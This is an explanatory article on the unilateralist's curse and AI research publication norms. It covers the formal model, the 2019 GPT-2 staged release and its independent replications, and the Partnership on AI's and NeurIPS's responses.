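# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Publication of AI Research

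## Why a group of well-meaning agents releases too much

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a risky step too often when any one member can take it alone. Every member may want the best for everybody, but the one with the most favourable estimate of the step decides for all of them. In publishing, a single release is enough to make a result or model public, and nobody can take it back. AI researchers have used the idea, first prominently in the 2019 dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2, to discuss when a developer should hold back a result or model that others could also publish.

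Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Thomas Douglas of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics named the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) opens with the example of a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences or a weapon. Most of the team think the risk is too great, but one member disagrees and makes the discovery public by mentioning it at a conference.

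Ethicists already called the scientists' dilemma the dual-use problem. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, discusses knowledge that could serve good and bad ends, where the risk of misuse is high enough to make it unclear whether a scientist may go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues add that the size of the group matters. The HIV team's secret is safe only while every member keeps it, so each additional member makes a leak more likely, however careful they all are.

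The other examples in the main text come largely from nuclear physics, biotechnology, geoengineering and the press, and none concerns AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could sustain a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he did net harm. They are more willing to say that Thomas Austin did harm when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 as a grazier there.

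### The model and its numbers

Suppose that N agents each consider the same initiative. Its true value to the common good is V*, which none of them can observe. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent draws from one distribution, with F(x) as the chance that an error falls below x. Each agent acts if her estimate comes out above zero. When V* is negative, an agent rightly holds back as long as her error stays below −V*, which happens with probability F(−V*). All N of them hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore

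P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If an initiative has a true value of V* = −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents, 49.9% with four (Bostrom and colleagues write that it "passes" 50% here), 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The agents in a larger group are no less careful than the lone agent, but the risk approaches certainty as N grows, unless the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

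Good initiatives do not face the same problem. If V* = +1, the group fails to act only when every member wrongly decides against the initiative, and for four agents the probability of that is below 0.1%. A reversible step does less damage, but the problem remains in a milder form because people must notice the harm and spend resources undoing it.

The same problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate the value of an item, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and by more when there are more bidders. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group of independent, moderately reliable judges comes close to the truth on average. But in a unilateralist situation, the most extreme estimate determines the outcome, regardless of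 the average.

All the agents in the model care only about the common good, and their individual estimates are not biased towards optimism or pessimism. A company that profits from a release has a further reason to get the decision wrong, but the model produces the 58% figure for five agents without any profit motive.

By the same argument, a group acts too seldom when any one member can block an initiative, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where some vetoes may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. If errors are normally distributed, the probabilities are the same as in the case of unilateral release. If each of five reviewers can veto a paper whose true value is +1, they will block it 58% of the time. Giving everyone a veto over publication therefore replaces the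 bias toward release with an equal bias against it.

The problem can also arise when an action takes more than one agent. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the argument to groups that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, considers a step that any two members can take together. In the model above, with ten agents and V* = −1, requiring a second willing agent cuts the chance of wrongful action from 82% to 49%, which is still three times the risk when there is only one agent.

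### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome, whatever the others want. They propose a principle of conformity, which says that each member should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply.

The most obvious remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. If five agents pool their estimates and act on the average, they wrongly act only about 1% of the time when V* = −1. But talking can take a lot of time and effort, the agents may not know who the others are, and people who have heard the same facts often still disagree. When the decision is whether to publish, briefing the other agents may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

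An agent who cannot consult anybody can discount her own estimate. She asks what the initiative is worth on the assumption that she is the most optimistic member of the group, since only then does her choice change the outcome. Sensible bidders do this at auctions, where economists call it bid shading. In symbols, she replaces her ordinary belief about V* with

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win),

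where "win" means that hers is the deciding estimate. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which the true values of initiatives, like the errors, follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero. In a group of two, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four for an estimate above 1. The authors doubt that people can do such sums in practice, since real choices seldom come with values on a single scale.

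The remaining way is to keep one's opinion and give up the decision. The authors' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule works to some extent: if only the tallest member may decide, the group is exactly as reliable as its tallest member. They put forward three more acceptable norms of deference:

- Follow existing institutions, such as laws and customs, where general obedience to them would cancel the bias. After two studies that some people thought useful to makers of bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for material open to misuse.
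- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, and abide by the result. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 agreed on guidelines.
- Where no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if you judge that a majority would be in favour.

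Agents can hold the imagined vote without communicating. It helps even if they overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most optimistic agents know they are optimists.

The table shows the model's results for several policies when an initiative is bad by one standard deviation and when it is good by the same amount.

| Policy | Group acts when V* = −1 (wrongly) | Group acts when V* = +1 (rightly) |
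|---|---|---|
| Four agents, each acting on any positive estimate | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Four agents, each acting only on an estimate above 1 | 8.8% | 94% |
| One designated member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote of five | 3% | 97% |
| Five agents pool their estimates | 1% | 99% |

The four agents who raise their threshold for release prevent most of the bad releases but also lose about one good release in seventeen. Voting prevents more bad releases and loses fewer good ones than relying on one member's judgement, because one wild estimate cannot decide a majority vote. But the voters must be able to find one another, and those who are outvoted must keep their word.

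### Correlated errors and the boundary of the group

All these figures assume independent errors, but real experts read the same papers and share the same blind spots. If every agent makes the same error, the risk at V* = −1 stays at 16% for any N. If half the variance of each error is common to all ten agents, at least one acts wrongly about 54% of the time, compared with 82% when errors are independent. The curse is therefore worst in a field where teams differ in training and outlook.

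Correlation also makes voting a weaker remedy. A vote among people with identical errors also goes wrong 16% of the time, and voting cannot correct an enthusiasm or a fear that the whole field shares. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the published article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that in practice agents will have overlapping information and be unsure how many others there are. They say that the model can accommodate this but would become far more complex. They also cite work showing that a certain amount of correlation does not harm voting.

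The number of agents depends in turn on who belongs to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues leave largely open. Polling only those able to act is simple, but it over-represents enthusiasts, since some people lack the ability only because they decided early on that the project was a bad idea. It may also leave out millions of people who would bear the consequences. Including outsiders is difficult when the question is whether to reveal a secret, because they cannot judge what they do not know and telling them would reveal it. If the vote is only imagined, the working paper suggests that the experts ask how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret and were deciding whether to release it into a world that did not. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding any party that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

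Whether a group votes to release information can depend on who gets a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with the clearance to leak them presumably thought he should not, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. A vote that included the American public might have gone the other way. In its working-paper version, "The Unilateralist's Curse" acknowledges a related worry, that a principle which helps insiders coordinate may strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would rather see fall apart.

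### Objections from history, institutions and game theory

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the problem is broader than Ellsberg. They say it is unclear from history whether general obedience to the principle of conformity would have done good, because mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what people now count as progress. In the working paper, they went further and called it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have heeded the Church.

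"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that unilateral acts have often turned out well. People may remember those acts and forget a larger number of small failures. Past societies may also have deferred to authority so heavily that the curse pushed them towards the right level of boldness. If so, removing the curse while the deference remained would have made things worse. The paper suggests that scientists today, who win prizes for originality, have shed much of that deference. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it, and the case for conformity in any given field depends on how much deference remains there.

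Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the concession as the main lesson. He lists forces that still hold people back, including loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, and he thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. In areas that do call for caution, such as weapons technology, he thinks the dangers are well known and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. In his view, people who want others to refrain should argue from specific harms.

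Readers answered Hornbein in the comments under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. One pointed out that the curse concerns people who share a goal but differ in their estimates, so Galileo and Ellsberg fit the model badly. The Church did not share Galileo's values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Another argued that technology increasingly lets one actor do something global and irreversible, so a long record of harmless boldness is weak evidence about the next case. A third defended part of Hornbein's position. If nine people in ten take their opinion from the same guru, the majority amounts to one opinion, and pressure to conform destroys the independent thinking that makes a majority worth consulting. That reader advised people to think unilaterally and act multilaterally, which is close to the authors'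 own slogan. Together, the replies limit the principle to cases where the parties share aims and an error would be hard to undo. They do not refute Hornbein's demand for specific harms, since the arithmetic does not show whether V* is negative.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford colleague who had studied the game theory of the curse in 2012, raised a more practical doubt in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016). He accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem before individuals need to. For example, a chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Similarly, entrepreneurs usually fail, but society gains from their attempts. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) provides a formal counterpart by analysing a search in which one success is enough. If each of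 N searchers independently has a chance p of naming the right box, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and any pressure towards agreement lowers that figure. The 2016 model of the curse uses the same expression for the probability of wrongful action. Independence makes it more likely that somebody takes the decisive step, so whether it helps depends on whether that step leads to a discovery or a disaster.

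The best answer to Armstrong comes from his own exceptions. He says the curse deserves most attention where disasters are rare and extreme, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new, and he names future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. His chemist can be bold because others can still stop the drug, but a researcher who publishes a dangerous method has no later check to rely on. National law may not provide one either. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if every scientist obeys her own government, the unilateralist situation recurs among countries, and the most permissive one decides the outcome.

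A subtler objection from game theory is that rational agents would largely escape the curse. Suppose that each of five scientists has a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and that a paper is initially as likely to be good as bad. If all of them simply followed their impressions, a scientist with a favourable one could reason that her choice matters only if the other four have stayed silent. All four must then have had unfavourable impressions, and the chance that the paper is good drops to about 4%, so she should stay silent too. But if everybody reasons this way, she learns nothing from the others' silence and may as well trust her own impression. In the stable solution, each scientist publishes on a favourable impression only some of the time. For fifteen scientists that is about 15% of the time, and a bad paper then gets published in 43% of cases, against 99% if they all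 follow their impressions.

This corrects a common misreading, since the curse is a result about agents who take their own estimates at face value. But it solves less of the problem than it appears to. Bostrom and colleagues include the same reasoning among their remedies, and an error rate of 43% is still high, when a simple majority vote of the fifteen would be wrong about 2% of the time.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and had laypeople play games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants usually imposed the event too often, because they often did so when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative,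 even though others might know more.

Baldava's student simulation in *Unilateralist* recreates one of the games, in which a group wins a prize by opening the right one of two boxes and any member can force the choice of the second box. He approximates the players' behaviour with a confidence threshold for acting, which is about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of forty. The best threshold rises from about 75% to 96% over the same range. Ordinary caution is therefore roughly right in a small group, but the players hardly become more cautious as the group grows.

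Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which sometimes made them decline to impose an event even when it looked desirable. This reluctance was usually too weak to offset the bias, but it did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

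## GPT-2 in 2019 and the two attempts to reproduce it

The dispute that brought the curse into AI research began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could continue them in the same style for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

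OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the laboratory: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and a technical paper, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the results, but hoped that few could do so at first, which would give AI researchers time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

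Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs the decision from interviews. While OpenAI was developing the model in 2018, people urged its staff not to release it before the American midterm elections. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model and described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for it. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such models in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the subject first. A senior member of staff also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic, because researchers needed to practise caution before it became important. Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team made a similar point on the day of the announcement, in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. He said that laboratories had withheld work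 before, but that OpenAI was openly giving misuse as its reason in order to establish a norm.

### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI described its plan as a staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, with study in between. It had released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. It then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

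Four outside groups studied the model in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraphs and asked people whether the results were credible. People found hand-picked samples credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger ones, close to the score for the real article. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the ideology of each. Researchers at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin worked on statistical methods for detecting GPT-2's text.

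OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, and almost no sign that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues described this as minimal evidence of misuse. Monitoring forums reveals little about states and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan in public. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models. But those actors could train their own model, so delaying the release would mainly have held up the less capable people whom OpenAI could watch.

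In the same report, OpenAI admitted that motivated actors could replicate the model independently even if it never released it. It also said it had been "largely unable" to find out how far such replications had got, because research groups usually keep their results private until they publish.

### The critics of 2019

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of a replication in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He calculated that 80 graphics processors could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could do it with about $20,000 worth of hardware. Withholding the model therefore gave people at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought worthwhile. But it also shut out small organisations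 and did nothing to stop a foreign power that wanted to swing an election. He thought the public would defend itself better with the same tools, and he ended undecided about whether withholding was right.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had handled the release. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and it had published a list of risks without rigorously assessing them. It had also borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. Here there was no manufacturer to warn and no date for disclosure. EFF feared that other large laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish less.

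Two essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, disagreed about whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as the atom bomb, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People are harder to fool once they know that photographs can be altered, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. He concluded that society would adapt to machine-written text as it had to Photoshop, and that OpenAI should at most delay release until a fixed date.

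Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people depend far more on written language than they ever did on photographs. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Masses of false comments opposing American net-neutrality rules had been recognizable because they reused nearly the same text, but a model like GPT-2 could write each comment differently. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did, and he valued its decision largely as low-stakes practice.

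EFF called the withholding a "unilateral decision". OpenAI did decide alone, but it did not block release in Bostrom and colleagues' sense. It could make the public wait for a model like GPT-2, but it could not stop another group from building and releasing one. Anyone able to rebuild the model could then choose alone whether to release it, and OpenAI's announcement had shown them that rebuilding it was possible.

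EFF's charge fits better if the initiative is the custom of open publication, which a prominent laboratory can weaken by ignoring it. EFF also wanted laboratories to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before making such decisions, which resembles the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose.

### Leahy's copy

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model. He said he would release it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind, and he asked for counterarguments. He had spent about 200 hours on the project. He got most of what he needed from OpenAI's published code, and Google gave him free computing that he valued at about $43,000.

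Leahy told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information, and that its secrecy had made GPT-2 more exciting to copy. Withholding GPT-2 had therefore attracted at least one more person who might release it. Leahy's motives only partly fit the unilateralist's curse, because he was initially suspicious of OpenAI's aims and also estimated the risk differently.

Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had included in its announcement, such as how Russia had spread disinformation during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards release. Then he spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make a future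 superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris granted that releasing this particular model would do little harm, but argued that researchers would one day build something far more dangerous, and that by then they needed to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague had doubts.

Leahy accepted that argument at once. Six days after his first post, he announced that he would not release the model, although he stood by most of what he had written. Exchanging information had narrowed the disagreement but not ended it, and he deferred for a reason that did not depend on who was right about GPT-2.

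By then Leahy also knew his copy was poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he compared it with GPT-2 on tests of next-word prediction, in which a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, 18.7 and 36.5 on three of the tests, and his copy scored 109, 43.8 and 202. He doubted his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February. He still thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

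The unilateralist's curse entered the discussion in June 2019, when a LessWrong contributor wrote that Leahy had shown how to avoid it. Leahy had considered overturning OpenAI's decision alone, but had first explained his reasons at length and listened to the replies. A commenter answered that holding back a model weaker than one already public was purely symbolic, and suspected that Leahy had yielded because important people had treated him with respect. The contributor conceded that he had formed most of his opinion while he believed the copy was as good as the original. Another reader would have preferred a private email to a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris confirmed that he got in touch only because Leahy had gone public.

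The commenter was right that Leahy gave up little by withholding a weak copy. He did give something up, however, because he believed he had found the faults in his training set-up and could easily fix them, and he chose not to continue. His case shows that a public warning can start a useful discussion, but not whether he would have held back a model that worked.

Observers drew this link to the curse. OpenAI's staff did not use the term in their February announcement, August statement or November report, but they described the same kind of problem. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what other groups decide.

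### The laboratories that waited

Several better-equipped groups also held back, for various reasons. In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model like GPT-2 built to write fake news so they could study defences against it. They published the training code but withheld the largest version from the public, giving it only to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he thought keeping such models from researchers was more dangerous than releasing them, but he did not want to antagonise colleagues who disagreed.

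Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff explained that the company had borrowed too much from GPT-2 to release one first. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights. An OpenAI interviewee thought NVIDIA withheld the weights because it feared bad publicity.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs came closest to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. It said that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

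### The Brown University release

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August and concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet made a full-sized model public. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter model online. It generally scored a little worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

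In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two reasons for releasing their model. They argued first that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to rebuild. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt it, at an estimated computing cost of about $50,000, so many other people could do the same. They also argued that large language models were the best available way to detect machine-written text, so releasing one would help defenders.

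Replication was somewhat harder than claimed. The students adapted the code that the Grover team had published, and Google supplied the computing. They used $500,000 worth of it to train ten models, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan later told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. He also said that Google wanted to show off its chips and had asked the students to release the model quietly. Leahy had failed despite similar help. After the February announcement, a New York University professor had predicted that one person with enough computing could reproduce the results in a month or two, but the first public model of comparable strength took just over six months. Part of that delay was due to restraint, since OpenAI already knew of several groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form but had not released a full-sized version.

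The argument about detection was weaker than it looked in August. Solaiman and colleagues later built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. It did better than detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Training it required samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had been publishing since May for all four sizes of the model. A developer can therefore give defenders much of what they need without releasing the weights. But OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%, and no available detector met that standard.

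Discussion before action was possible as a remedy in 2019, but it depended on whether somebody answered an email. The students had written to GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions and received no answer, and they never told OpenAI's policy team that they planned a release. OpenAI complained in August that it was often unclear whom to approach at other organisations about unreleased work. Leahy talked to OpenAI within a day of his public announcement, but the two students, who released a working model, never had that conversation.

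In September the Grover team released its largest model, saying that similar ones were now public. The software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion parameters the same month. It had not consulted OpenAI, but it had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November, and one of its senior members admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. In its November report, OpenAI thanked Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen for their comments on earlier drafts.

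Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model out of malicious people's reach for about four to seven months. The Brown students shortened that period by less than it might seem, because OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, and it did so eleven weeks after the students released theirs.

### GPT-2 in hindsight

Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI had thought too risky to publish, at around $20. Much larger models were by then free to download. He was commenting on a retrospective by Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic. Clark believed that people who understand a technology can foresee what will go wrong, but that they have a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how badly. He thought this was a serious problem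 for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy, and he warned that governments seldom give back the powers they receive.

Clark still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically. In a passage quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, he argued that it helps to have more people tracking capabilities, no matter how fast the technology advances, because sensible discussion needs a base of facts.

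If OpenAI overestimated the danger, as Clark's account suggests, releasing GPT-2 may have been a good initiative. In that case, the people who released copies did no harm, and those who waited lost a few months' use of the model. The episode is better evidence about whether research groups can jointly withhold work than about the damage done when one group releases it anyway.

In 2025, OpenAI went further than Clark. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company now described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". OpenAI attributed this caution to a belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, would arrive in a sudden leap, so the only way to prepare was to rehearse on weaker systems. Brundage, who had left OpenAI, replied that this belief had played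 no part. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and learned something from each one, as it now claimed to do with its products. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution.

The record from 2019 supports Brundage's main point. On the day of the announcement, he told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress. OpenAI was also right to say later that its staff saw GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, as they told Shevlane. But Brundage's account makes the release sound more planned than it was. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not announce a staged release until May.

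## The Partnership on AI's recommendations for publishing AI research

In 2019, each group that rebuilt GPT-2 decided for itself whether to release its copy, because the field had no common rules. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, set out to develop publication norms, which are shared expectations about what researchers release, when, to whom and after what review.

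The project grew out of a dinner that the Partnership and OpenAI hosted in early March 2019, within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company, deciding whether to publish a breakthrough that somebody could misuse, such as a system that generates video or finds security flaws in software. The guests recognised that other laboratories might publish similar work anyway, so refusing might only delay it by months or years. In that case, the useful question was what defences people could build in the meantime.

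In a survey of 20 researchers after the dinner, some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. But Leibowicz and colleagues found that the researchers agreed any restrictions should be the same across the field. This matters for the unilateralist's curse because a laboratory achieves little by withholding research that another laboratory releases.

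In May 2020 the Partnership held two public workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) drew on them and made six proposals of its own, including a scoring system for peer review. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for severity and add up the results. If the average of the reviewers' totals was too high, the journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions. Averaging the totals resembles the pooling of estimates that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But the score leaves out benefits, so it would not show whether publication was good on balance.

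The Institute also considered whether strict rules would create a "black market", in which researchers publicise rejected work by other means. It thought this unlikely because researchers need recognised publications for their careers. GPT-2 is a counterexample, since the Brown University students did not need a journal's approval to release their copy of the model.

### The six recommendations

The Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published on 6 May 2021, contains two recommendations for each of three groups.

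The Partnership on AI recommends that individual researchers state in their papers what the work contributes, why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing it used. Readers can then weigh the benefits against the risks and judge how easily somebody else could train a similar model. The Partnership suggests that the discussion of consequences should be proportional to the size of the advance. It also recommends that researchers routinely discuss consequences in seminars and with people from other disciplines. This was not standard practice at most institutions, and the Partnership thought it could reveal less risky ways of doing the same research.

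Research leaders should review possible consequences from when a project is proposed, because it is easier to change a plan than a finished result. They should also praise people who point out risks. Researchers may otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing funding, having a paper rejected or being overtaken by another group during a long review.

The Partnership on AI recommends that conferences and journals make authors' discussion of consequences part of peer review. Publication brings jobs, grants and prestige, so these venues have influence over researchers. Ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the authors had considered the consequences. The last recommendation is that experts from several disciplines review risky papers separately, because assessing harm takes different skills from assessing technical merit. This review could lead to cuts in a paper, a staged release, or access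 to the code for vetted people only. The Partnership warns against relying on the authors' own account of the risks, because that would reward them for hiding the worst ones.

Neither the white paper nor the Partnership on AI's project page uses the term "unilateralist's curse". The white paper cites Bostrom only for his work on information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The project page does, however, describe scenarios with similar problems. In one, an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch its own system without them. In another, a student rebuilds a system from the parts that its developer thought safe to publish, and releases it.

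The table shows how far each recommendation would take the decision out of one laboratory's hands.

| Recommendation | Must researchers consult outsiders? | Does another laboratory get a say? | Does it bind anyone who publishes outside conferences and journals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report more in papers | No | No | No, but the Partnership urges authors to do it everywhere |
| Discuss consequences routinely | No, only encouraged | No | No |
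| Review projects early | No, outside advice is optional | No | Only within a laboratory that adopts it |
| Commend people who point out risks | No | No | No |
| Assess the discussion of consequences in peer review | Yes, through the reviewers | Not on whether the work is too risky to publish | No |
| Review risky papers separately | Yes, if somebody flags the paper | Only if its staff are among the experts | No |

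Bostrom and colleagues propose three norms of deference, and the white paper's recommendations come closest to the norm of following existing institutions. The separate review would give AI researchers an institution to defer to, much like the journals' screening agreement of 2003. The white paper proposes nothing like a majority vote among the laboratories able to publish.

It does not ask researchers to imagine such a vote either. The project page lists questions for them, including how likely another group is to make the same discovery and how soon. But what other groups will do can differ from what they would vote for. In the summer of 2019, a researcher with a replication of GPT-2 could reasonably have expected somebody to release one soon and concluded that waiting was pointless. An imagined vote might still have favoured waiting, since several groups with replications were holding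 back.

The recommendations could still reduce the curse by making each researcher's estimate more accurate. In the model with five agents and a true value of −1, halving the spread of their errors would cut the risk of wrongful action from 58% to 11%, but reducing the spread by a tenth would cut it only to 51%. Without coordination, the benefit of the recommendations therefore depends on how much researchers learn from thinking about consequences, which the white paper does not measure.

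### The NeurIPS experiment

The white paper's main large-scale example is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement of its potential broader impact, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors received little official guidance. According to the Partnership on AI, some authors thought they should explain how their work would benefit society, while others wrote only about harms.

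The conference did not reject papers solely because of a poor statement. Reviewers could separately flag ethical concerns, and the programme chairs sent 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised them.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year and introduced a checklist (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021, *AI Ethics Statements*). The conference still encouraged authors to discuss negative effects, and *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) reports that it could now reject papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers from many disciplines for the 2021 round. This was close to the Partnership's sixth recommendation, but the white paper probably did not prompt the checklist, which the conference had announced that March.

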